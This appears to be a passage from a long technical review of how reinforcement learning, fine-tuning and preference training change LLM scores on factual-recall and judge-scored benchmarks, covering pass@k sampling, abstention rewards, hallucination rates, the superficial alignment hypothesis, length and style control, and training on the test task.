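To find out whether the training had added facts or made existing ones easier to produce, Yang and colleagues let each model answer every question up to 256 times and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. If the correct answer has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An answer with a probability of 1% is very unlikely to be the model's first choice, but it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts.

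After reinforcement learning, the models solved about as many questions in one or two attempts as they had previously solved in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the gap between the old and new versions narrowed substantially. The old versions could therefore already produce most of the answers gained, and the training made those answers more likely.

A single success in 256 attempts is weak evidence that a model knows something, because a model picking at random from 200 countries has a 72% chance of naming the right one at least once. Removing shared facts provides better evidence. The training then contained no information about which of a model's unlikely answers to a test question was correct, so most of that information must have been in the parameters already. Learning what sort of answer a particular test expects, such as a full name rather than a surname, is unlikely to explain all of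 the improvement, because training on one dataset also raised scores on the others, apart from SimpleQA.

The team also sorted the questions each model initially got wrong by how often the right answer had appeared in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning corrected about 52% of the errors on Natural Questions when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. Many of the original errors were therefore failures to recall facts rather than failures to encode them. Other researchers have examined this distinction directly in finished models.

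### How much ordinary post-training could add

Models with identical pre-training can differ by five points on TriviaQA. Both coder models in the DeepSeek comparison trailed by less than the table's smallest TriviaQA gain from reinforcement learning.

However, Yang and colleagues trained for eight passes on thousands of questions much like those in the test. Few developers would do this by accident, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for the coder models used only code and mathematics. Even with such similar questions, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation changed TriviaQA scores by between −1.2 and +3.0 points, so post-training on everyday requests probably adds less.

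When the team replaced the judge with exact matching as the training reward, the gain on Natural Questions fell from 13–16 points to 1–4. Exact matching gives no reward to a correct answer in unexpected wording, so the models had far fewer rewarded answers to learn from.

Gains were also smaller when the models could reason before answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two of the same starting models and a newer reasoning model on factual questions with a similar reward. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points across Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Reasoning already helps a model retrieve some facts, which may leave less for training to improve. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found that six models that reasoned first improved by an average of only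 3.2% on TriviaQA, though it trained them for two passes on 3,609 questions.

These figures make it less likely that general-purpose alignment raised the DeepSeek chat models' TriviaQA scores by five points. The gap could also exist because post-training lowered the coder models' scores.

### Fine-tuning that hides facts

Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow task can sharply lower scores on factual questions. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to answer four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA with the correct option and an explanation. They then tested the models on TriviaQA and the non-medical subjects of MMLU.

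| Model | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | Non-medical MMLU before | Non-medical MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 65.0 | 44.0 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (chat) | 33.0 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chat) | 30.6 | 1.0 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

Every TriviaQA score fell by at least nine points while every MMLU score rose slightly. TriviaQA and MMLU cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice versions of a set of TriviaQA questions. On this set, fine-tuning lowered the open-ended score from 63.1 to 43.8 but hardly changed the multiple-choice score, so the models could still choose correct answers that they no longer gave to the open-ended questions.

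The team then examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had not. Excess text or a wrong format caused 77.3% of these failures. Sometimes the model gave the correct answer and then added an explanation, as it had learned to do in its medical training, and exact matching marked the response wrong. When the team put four solved examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly. It could therefore have lost the relevant facts for at most 10% of them.

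This makes it harder to attribute the DeepSeek gap to this kind of post-training. The TriviaQA prompts in that comparison already contained five solved examples, and most of the losses disappeared under similar conditions. In comparisons without solved examples, the same effect could easily produce a gap of ten points or more.

Scoring can change the result as much as training does. Two teams tested the released chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA before training it further. Chen and colleagues used exact matching and obtained 33.0, while Yang and colleagues used a judge and obtained 49.4. Their prompts and test questions also differed somewhat, but the 16-point difference is larger than any TriviaQA gain in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

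Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss, using 10,000 short passages of Wikipedia-style text from which they had removed TriviaQA answers. When they mixed ordinary next-token training on these passages into the medical fine-tuning, Llama's TriviaQA score fell to 32.9, compared with 44.0 after medical fine-tuning alone. When they instead trained the model to keep the original model's next-token probabilities on the passages, the score rose to 51.6. This recovered over a third of the loss, although the passages supplied none of the answers.

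### Weakening the instruction tuning

Ordinary chat post-training can also cost a model some accuracy on short-answer tasks. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, measured this without any new training. They took the base and chat versions of 18 open models and mixed their parameters:

W(λ) = W_base + λ (W_chat − W_base).

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, setting it to 1 gives the chat model, and values in between give a model with weaker post-training. This method is called partial adaptation. The team tested nine values of λ on 21 established language tasks, with solved examples in each prompt.

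None of the 18 models did best at full strength, and in half of them the chat version scored below its base. For Llama 3 8B, the base scored 59.4, the chat version 58.3 and an equal mixture of the two 61.9. The team picked the best λ using the same tasks it used to report the gains, which slightly inflates the mixtures' scores, but the pattern is too regular to be due to that choice alone. The tasks include classification and reading as well as factual questions, so the averages do not show how much of the improvement was in recall.

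The mixtures usually did worse on open-ended requests. The equal mixture of Llama 3 8B scored almost 16 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the chat version. For some larger models the loss was small. With λ at 0.625, Llama 2 70B gained about 3.6 points on the short-answer tasks and lost at most 1% of its AlpacaEval win rate. So if two chat models share a base, one could score lower on short-answer tasks and higher on open-ended requests because its developer applied stronger post-training. DeepSeek's 16B coder model shows this pattern, behind on TriviaQA and slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, but there is no direct evidence that stronger post-training was the cause.

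### Reinforcing a model's own errors

Most reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. A model that reasons first can make several false statements and still reach a correct answer, and the reward then makes the whole text more probable, including the errors. Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models retain these errors. They trained six models on TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of articles and stories, collected false statements from reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it.

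The rate rose by 4.8 points on average. It rose by 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set, which had received no reward. On TriviaQA, whether the model had corrected itself later in the same reasoning made almost no difference. This matters because between 27% and 46% of the sentences in the TriviaQA reasoning contained an error.

The effect was strongest on hard questions. A likely reason is the way the training method weights answers. If a fraction p of the answers in a group is correct, each correct answer gets the weight

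A = √((1 − p) / p).

When only one answer in a group of five is correct, it has a weight of 2, but when four are correct, each has a weight of 0.5. Errors in the lone correct answer's reasoning also get the larger weight. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, hard questions were the most useful. Questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equal number that it usually got right. Their models gave no reasoning, so there were no intermediate errors to reinforce.

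TriviaQA scores still rose slightly, so Atmakuru and Goyal did not find that the remembered errors outweighed the benefits. Choosing a false statement from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted. Their results do show that post-training can give a model false beliefs that its pre-training data did not contain, which the rule that facts come from pre-training does not account for. After training rewarded the error, models also chose "None of the above" 7.2 points less often when it was the right answer.

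### Guessing and declining

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or decline to answer. Post-training strongly affects which it does, because the reward determines when a guess pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k. A model whose best answer has probability p of being correct expects p − k(1 − p) from guessing, which is positive when

p > k / (1 + k).

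When k is 0, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, a guess never scores lower than a refusal. When k is 1, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training a model to decline to answer. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning in which "I don't know" is the target answer for questions the model got wrong. TruthRL is reinforcement learning with the reward above and k at 1. UCPO is a variant that adjusts the reward for declining as training proceeds. The table shows the results for two starting models. The shares of correct and wrong answers are calculated from the published answer rates and error rates, and the net score is the correct share minus the wrong share.

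| Starting model and test | Training | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | R-Tuning | 73.9% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | UCPO | 74.2% | 68.7% | 5.5% | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | TruthRL | 90.1% | 80.3% | 9.8% | 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PopQA | R-Tuning | 15.2% | 11.3% | 3.9% | 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PopQA | UCPO | 36.7% | 14.2% | 22.6% | −8.4 |
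| Qwen 2.5 7B, PopQA | TruthRL | 19.7% | 14.0% | 5.7% | 8.2 |

The three Llama models share a starting point but differ by up to 15.6 points in TriviaQA accuracy. Much of that difference comes from how many questions they attempted. On PopQA, ranking the models by net score instead of accuracy reverses their order. UCPO has the highest accuracy by a fraction of a point but by far the lowest net score, because it attempted nearly twice as many questions as TruthRL and got most of the extra ones wrong.

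Developers cannot set this behaviour precisely. Zhang and colleagues repeated TruthRL with rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for declining to answer. In theory, a model should guess whenever it is more than 25% sure under the −0.5 reward, and only when it is more than 75% sure under the +0.5 reward. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across these two settings and the original.

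TriviaQA's usual scoring counts a refusal as an error. If a model refuses 10% of the questions and would have answered half of those correctly, its score drops five points with no loss of knowledge. Refusals at that rate would be enough to produce a gap the size of the DeepSeek one. However, solved examples in the prompt probably make refusals rarer, because every example shows an answer.

### Accuracy and hallucination in late 2026

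Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes separate figures for knowledge and guessing. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 open-ended questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines them, accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the net score subtracts the share answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is

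wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined),

or how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Readers can calculate the rest of the table from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
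|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | About 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude leads Gemini by about 9 points on accuracy but trails by 8 on the net score. The order reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a correct one. The accuracy gap is also poor evidence that Gemini stores fewer facts, because Gemini would have matched Claude's accuracy if it had attempted the questions in its fourth column and got about a quarter of them right.

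Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the firm's overall ranking to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Gemini therefore gets about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Claude about 8.4, so the model with the lower accuracy gets more points from this test.

Accuracy and guessing can change by very different amounts from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, on the test's earlier version, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Refusing more questions cannot raise accuracy by itself, so the newer model must also have answered more questions correctly, whether from better recall or from more stored facts. The scores do not show which, or at what stage of training either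 change happened. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

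## Experiments that change only the post-training: open-ended answers scored by judges

The rule of thumb that open-ended scores reflect alignment comes largely from an experiment at Meta. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Later experiments confirm that post-training alone can change AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores by tens of points. They also show that the base model contributes to these scores, which the rule of thumb does not predict.

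### A thousand examples

To create LIMA, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing instruction collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other chat models on 300 prompts. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

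Those rivals had different base models, so the comparisons mix the effects of pre-training and post-training. In one comparison that kept the base fixed, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA on the 52,000 examples of the older Alpaca dataset, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. In a further trial with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise ChatGPT's grades for the answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

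These results support the claim that a small amount of post-training data can substantially improve a model's results on judged tests. They also suggest that post-training matters on these tests, because LIMA and the Alpaca version shared a base model and people still preferred one to the other.

### Gains that continue with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks that a program can mark: mathematics, coding, questions that require several steps, and precise instructions. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

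P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. On such a curve, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so the gains do not stop after the first thousand examples.

The team also had GPT-4o classify the models' errors on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

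In another experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task. They measured accuracy and then used GPT-4o to judge which model's answers were better.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA version | Judge prefers task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
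| SubQA (multi-step questions) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA version, even though it was less than a third as accurate as its rival. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the LIMA version's conversational style. On SubQA, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so judges do not always reward style over correctness. But even a very large win rate does not establish that the winning model is more accurate.

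Lambert objects to the hypothesis on similar grounds in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that a few thousand examples can raise scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but says these gains do not always carry over to harder skills. He still agrees with part of the hypothesis, and thinks post-training mostly draws out and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has. His example is OLMoE Instruct, whose second version raised the average on his team's tests from 35 to 48 with most of the pre-training unchanged.

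Critics and supporters agree that a small amount of post-training can change a judge's verdict, so their dispute is mainly about mathematics, code and reasoning.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a target score on a task when it can use the model's weights for free:

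C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P whose score on T, using θ, is at least δ.

Here T is the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights. If the shortest program is very short, the model already contains almost everything the task requires. The hypothesis is that, with a pre-trained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

A program can adapt the model with a prompt containing solved examples, a set of fine-tuning data, or a small set of additional weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed the prompts and data as far as they could and counted the bits, including those of the script but not of standard software libraries. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so each result is an upper limit on that length.

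They tested Hugging Face's open model SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. Before adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. On translation from English to French, a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

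Reaching the best score took much more information. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval, and SmolLM3 improved on GSM8K until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After ordinary post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to either model. Post-training also raised the best score SmolLM3 could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

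The restatement supports part of each side's argument. Zhou and colleagues were right that very little information can unlock strong performance. Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert were right that a small amount often leaves room for improvement, which the new definition allows for by including the target score. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so their version describes a trade-off rather than giving a yes or no answer. The post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the improvement may come from training on the tested tasks, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

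None of their tasks used a judge. The definition would allow a judge's win rate as the score, and the GSM8K comparison between the two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 suggests that using win rate instead of accuracy could change the result sharply.

### Open-ended scores after each training stage

Open post-training recipes show how much each stage changes a judged score. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied similar recipes to three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and published scores after each stage. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores below are length-controlled win rates, and PopQA tests recall of facts.

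| Base model | Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | PopQA | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PopQA | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

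Preference training added 19 to 23 points on AlpacaEval at every model size and changed PopQA by at most 2.3 points, as the rule of thumb predicts. Reinforcement learning added very little on AlpacaEval, probably because its rewards came from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and following precise instructions.

Lambert and colleagues also tested three chat models that other developers had built from Llama 3.1 70B, and their AlpacaEval scores varied even more. Hermes 3 scored 28.4, Meta's own chat version 33.4, and Nemotron, which NVIDIA made by training Meta's chat version further, 66.1. Post-training alone can therefore account for a difference of almost 38 points, about 19 times DeepSeek-V2's lead over the larger coder model.

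The order of the stages matters less than their content. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) put reinforcement learning before preference training for the Swiss open models. It then added a stage that trained the 8B model to follow the project's charter of values.

| Stage | 8B, AlpacaEval | 8B, MMLU | 70B, AlpacaEval | 70B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 | 65.8 | 22.6 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.6 | 66.6 | 25.9 | 72.0 |
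| Preference training | 32.7 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Charter training | 42.7 | 70.6 | n/a | n/a |

Preference training again produced large gains of 12.1 points at 8B and 33.5 at 70B. On the first version of Arena-Hard, it added 13.9 and 38.8 points. The charter stage added another 10 points on AlpacaEval, although it was meant to teach the model a set of values.

The Apertus scores also show that preference training can change more than style. During this stage, MMLU scores rose by 4 to 5 points and scores on a test of tool use rose by about 13. Longer answers may have helped by giving the model more room to reason before answering, but a more polished conversational style is unlikely to explain gains on tests with fixed answers.

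Preference training seems to have this effect because of the contrast between the better and worse answers in each pair. Ettinger and colleagues took the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 Think, their reasoning model, and trained it further on only the better answers, which lowered its score on every test. Training on the full pairs produced gains. On AlpacaEval, a judge also chooses between two answers to one prompt. When they ran the same reinforcement learning on models with and without preference training, the model with it kept its lead on AlpacaEval.

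### Separating length and formatting from substance

Part of these gains may come from longer and more heavily formatted answers. During preference training, the average length of Apertus 70B's answers rose from 253 to 495 tokens, while its AlpacaEval score rose by 33.5 points. But length cannot explain every change, because reinforcement learning had earlier shortened the answers from 367 tokens to 253 while the score rose by 3.3 points.

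Length control and style control estimate how much of a preference comes from presentation. Both use logistic regression, a statistical model of how likely one answer is to win. In simplified form, the log-odds that model A's answer beats model B's are

log(P / (1 − P)) = (a − b) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in formatting).

The terms a and b are the models' strengths. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly the voters or the judge favour longer and more formatted answers. Length control on AlpacaEval corrects only for length, while style control on LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, also corrects for features such as headings, lists and bold text. After estimating the coefficients by regression, the analyst sets the style differences to zero and recalculates the win rate.

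For example, if A wins 60% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If its longer answers account for 0.25 of that, the remaining 0.16 gives a corrected win rate of 54%, so A's lead over an even split falls from ten points to four.

The regression can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it covers more of what the user asked for, so the regression can remove some real quality along with the effect of length. A confident tone or a flattering opening can also sway a judge without affecting any feature that the regression counts. A controlled score therefore estimates preference at equal length or formatting rather than substance alone.

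Even with length control, a model's AlpacaEval score can be a poor guide to its results on other tests. In the Tülu 3 comparison, Magpie 8B had the highest AlpacaEval score of the models around its size, 49.0, but the lowest average across all 12 tests, 49.3. Tülu 3 8B scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval and averaged 65.1. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in the comparison to formatting errors, so Magpie may have been more capable than its average suggests.

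The choice of judge also affects the score. The finished Apertus 8B model scored 42.7 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 47.2 in the project's release tests, which used the open model Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and controlled for length. Open-ended scores from different reports are therefore hard to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name.

### Gemma 2 before and after preference training

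Votes from people provide a check on judge models. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B on LMArena. One was Google's chat model, and the other was the same model after further training with SimPO, a form of preference training. LMArena turns votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of Δ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

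1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

| Type of prompt | SimPO's lead | Lead with style control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | +20 | +15 | −5 |
| Creative writing | +33 | +26 | −7 |
| Chinese | +40 | +27 | −13 |
| Hard prompts | +25 | +17 | −8 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 | −13 |
| Mathematics | +10 | −12 | −22 |

People preferred the SimPO version overall, but only slightly, since a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of the time. Controlling for style turned its small lead on mathematics into a small deficit and removed two thirds of its lead on coding. Boughorbel and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

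They suggest that the improvement "may be largely attributable to superficial factors". Their figures support this for mathematics and coding but not for the overall result, where style control removed only a quarter of the lead. The rest could come from better content or from aspects of style that the control does not measure.

The team also compared the models' internal activity using a crosscoder, a tool that finds patterns, called features, shared by two models. Another language model then labelled these features. A direct comparison of Google's chat model with the SimPO version found no features unique to either, so the team compared each with the base model. This identified 113 features specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version.

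Boughorbel and colleagues report that the share of features related to safety was 32.8% larger in the SimPO version, while the share related to hallucination detection was 68.5% smaller. These percentages rest on very few features. The published shares correspond to 18 safety features out of 112 in the chat model and 19 out of 89 in the SimPO version. Hallucination-detection features numbered four in the chat model and one in the SimPO version. The lack of any unique features in the direct comparison is more informative. It fits the view that preference training mostly changes how a model uses what it already has, although the method may also have been too coarse to detect small changes.

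### How the choice of prompts decides the winner

The Gemma results vary with the type of prompt, and the ranking of two models can too. The second version of Arena-Hard reports separate scores for creative writing and for hard prompts, many of which concern software and mathematics. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this version to test three chat models all built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. The three were the official chat version, INTELLECT-3, and Rufus-Air, which the team trained at Amazon.

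| Post-training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Official GLM-4.5-Air | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Rufus-Air before its final stage | 83.1 | 38.6 |
| Rufus-Air, finished | 89.1 | 53.0 |

Only the last of Rufus-Air's eight stages, reinforcement learning on human-style preferences, was aimed mainly at the quality of open-ended answers. The earlier stages concentrated on mathematics, code, following precise instructions and using tools. In supervised fine-tuning, mathematics and code made up 65% of the training tokens and general chat 12%.

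Before the final stage, Rufus-Air already led the official model by 28 points on hard prompts, while trailing it by almost 22 on creative writing. The overall winner would have depended on the mix. If h is the share of hard prompts in a combined test, Rufus-Air's lead at that point was

28.1h − 21.7(1 − h),

which is positive only when h is above about 44%. A test with 60% hard prompts would have favoured Rufus-Air by 8 points, and one with 30% would have favoured the official model by almost 7.

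The mix of prompts also affects how important alignment appears to be. The final stage, preference training, added 14.4 points on creative writing but 6.0 on hard prompts, partly because the score on hard prompts was already high. A developer who tested only on hard prompts would have concluded that preference training made a modest difference.

This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that subject matter explains DeepSeek-Coder-V2's large win on Arena-Hard, and weakens their claim that alignment explains its narrow losses elsewhere. Rufus-Air shows that a technically trained model can win by a wide margin on one set of prompts and lose on another without any general advantage in alignment. Rufus-Air got its technical training in post-training, whereas DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also had a great deal in pre-training, so one cannot tell from the pattern of scores which stage is responsible.

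### What the base model contributes

Lambert and colleagues tested their own Tülu 3 chat models and Meta's at both 8B and 70B, so their results cover four combinations of post-training and base model. The two base models differ mainly in size.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 8B base, Meta's post-training | 24.2 | 20.2 |
| 8B base, Tülu 3 post-training | 34.5 | 29.1 |
| 70B base, Meta's post-training | 33.4 | 46.4 |
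| 70B base, Tülu 3 post-training | 49.8 | 46.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the gap between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring cells is 25.6 points. Changing the base model adds 9.2 points under Meta's post-training and 15.3 under Tülu 3's. The Shapley split assigns 12.3 points to the base and 13.4 to the post-training, so the base accounts for nearly half of the gap on a test that supposedly reflects alignment.

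By the same calculation, the base model accounts for 21.8 of the 26.3 points on PopQA and post-training for 4.5. The base model matters more for recalled facts than for open-ended answers, as the rule of thumb implies, but contrary to the rule, it also affects open-ended answers.

The split is approximate. The interaction on AlpacaEval is 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 if each score has the error calculated earlier for that benchmark, so it could be due to chance. Either developer may also have used different recipes at the two sizes. The advantage of a larger base model may level off. Moving from 70B to 405B under the Tülu 3 recipe added only 1.6 points on AlpacaEval, although the score on PopQA, which was tested with fewer solved examples in the prompt, rose by 9.

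The Apertus models give stronger evidence of an interaction. The 8B and 70B models were 2.6 points apart on AlpacaEval after supervised fine-tuning and 26.7 points apart after preference training. If the team trained both models in much the same way, the larger base gained far more from the preference data, and a comparison before that stage would have missed almost all of its advantage. Lambert's account of post-training predicts this, because a stronger base has more useful behaviour to draw out.

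Comparing models of different sizes does not show what a change in pre-training data would do. Raghavendra and colleagues compared base models from different developers and found that, on tests with checkable answers, the better ones stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data. For judged tests, the closest case is from June 2024, when DeepSeek moved its chat model to the coder model's base. Both bases had 236 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the sharp rise in the Arena-Hard score, although a change in post-training might.

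## Statistical comparisons across many released models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a model, but they can test the hundreds that developers have released. With enough models, an analyst can control for a factor statistically instead of experimentally, for example by comparing models that used the same amount of pre-training computation. This approach has produced a strong result about MMLU, a weaker one about factual recall, and almost nothing about tests scored by judges.

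### Newer base models at equal computation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated each model's pre-training computation from its parameters and training tokens, with the formula used earlier for DeepSeek's models. They then split the models at November 2023, because around that time developers began to report test-task training, such as adding instruction data to pre-training or choosing data mixtures by their effect on benchmark scores. To compare the two groups, they fitted

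A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C its pre-training computation and r the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU. Below the threshold c, extra computation makes no difference. Above it, each unit of log C adds α to the accuracy. N equals 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so the coefficient θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. The error term ε covers everything else.

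That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from this training than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had led because they had already been trained on similar material, rather than because of better web text.

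The team then deliberately reproduced the advantage by fine-tuning only the older models on the task material. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher than their original versions on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the team trained both groups further on the same material, each difference fell to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. ARC and HellaSwag normally offer no lettered options, and the tester checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. In this format, newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points. Rewriting the same questions with lettered options gave the newer models a lead of 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, removing the letters cut their lead to less than a point. Both formats required the same facts, so the newer models were mainly better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know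 more.

The same models can also be split by training language. At equal computation, models trained on both English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the difference was about one point. Without that step, an analyst could easily have made the mistake of attributing the gap to the Chinese text.

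The result also holds fairly well for chat models, which are the subject of most disputed comparisons. Among 36 of them, the newer models' lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. It holds less well on harder tests:

| Test | Newer base models' lead | After the common fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
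| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The newer models' remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH were statistically significant. One possible reason is that the practice material didn't match these tests well. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. The newer models may still have some real advantage that this training did not remove.

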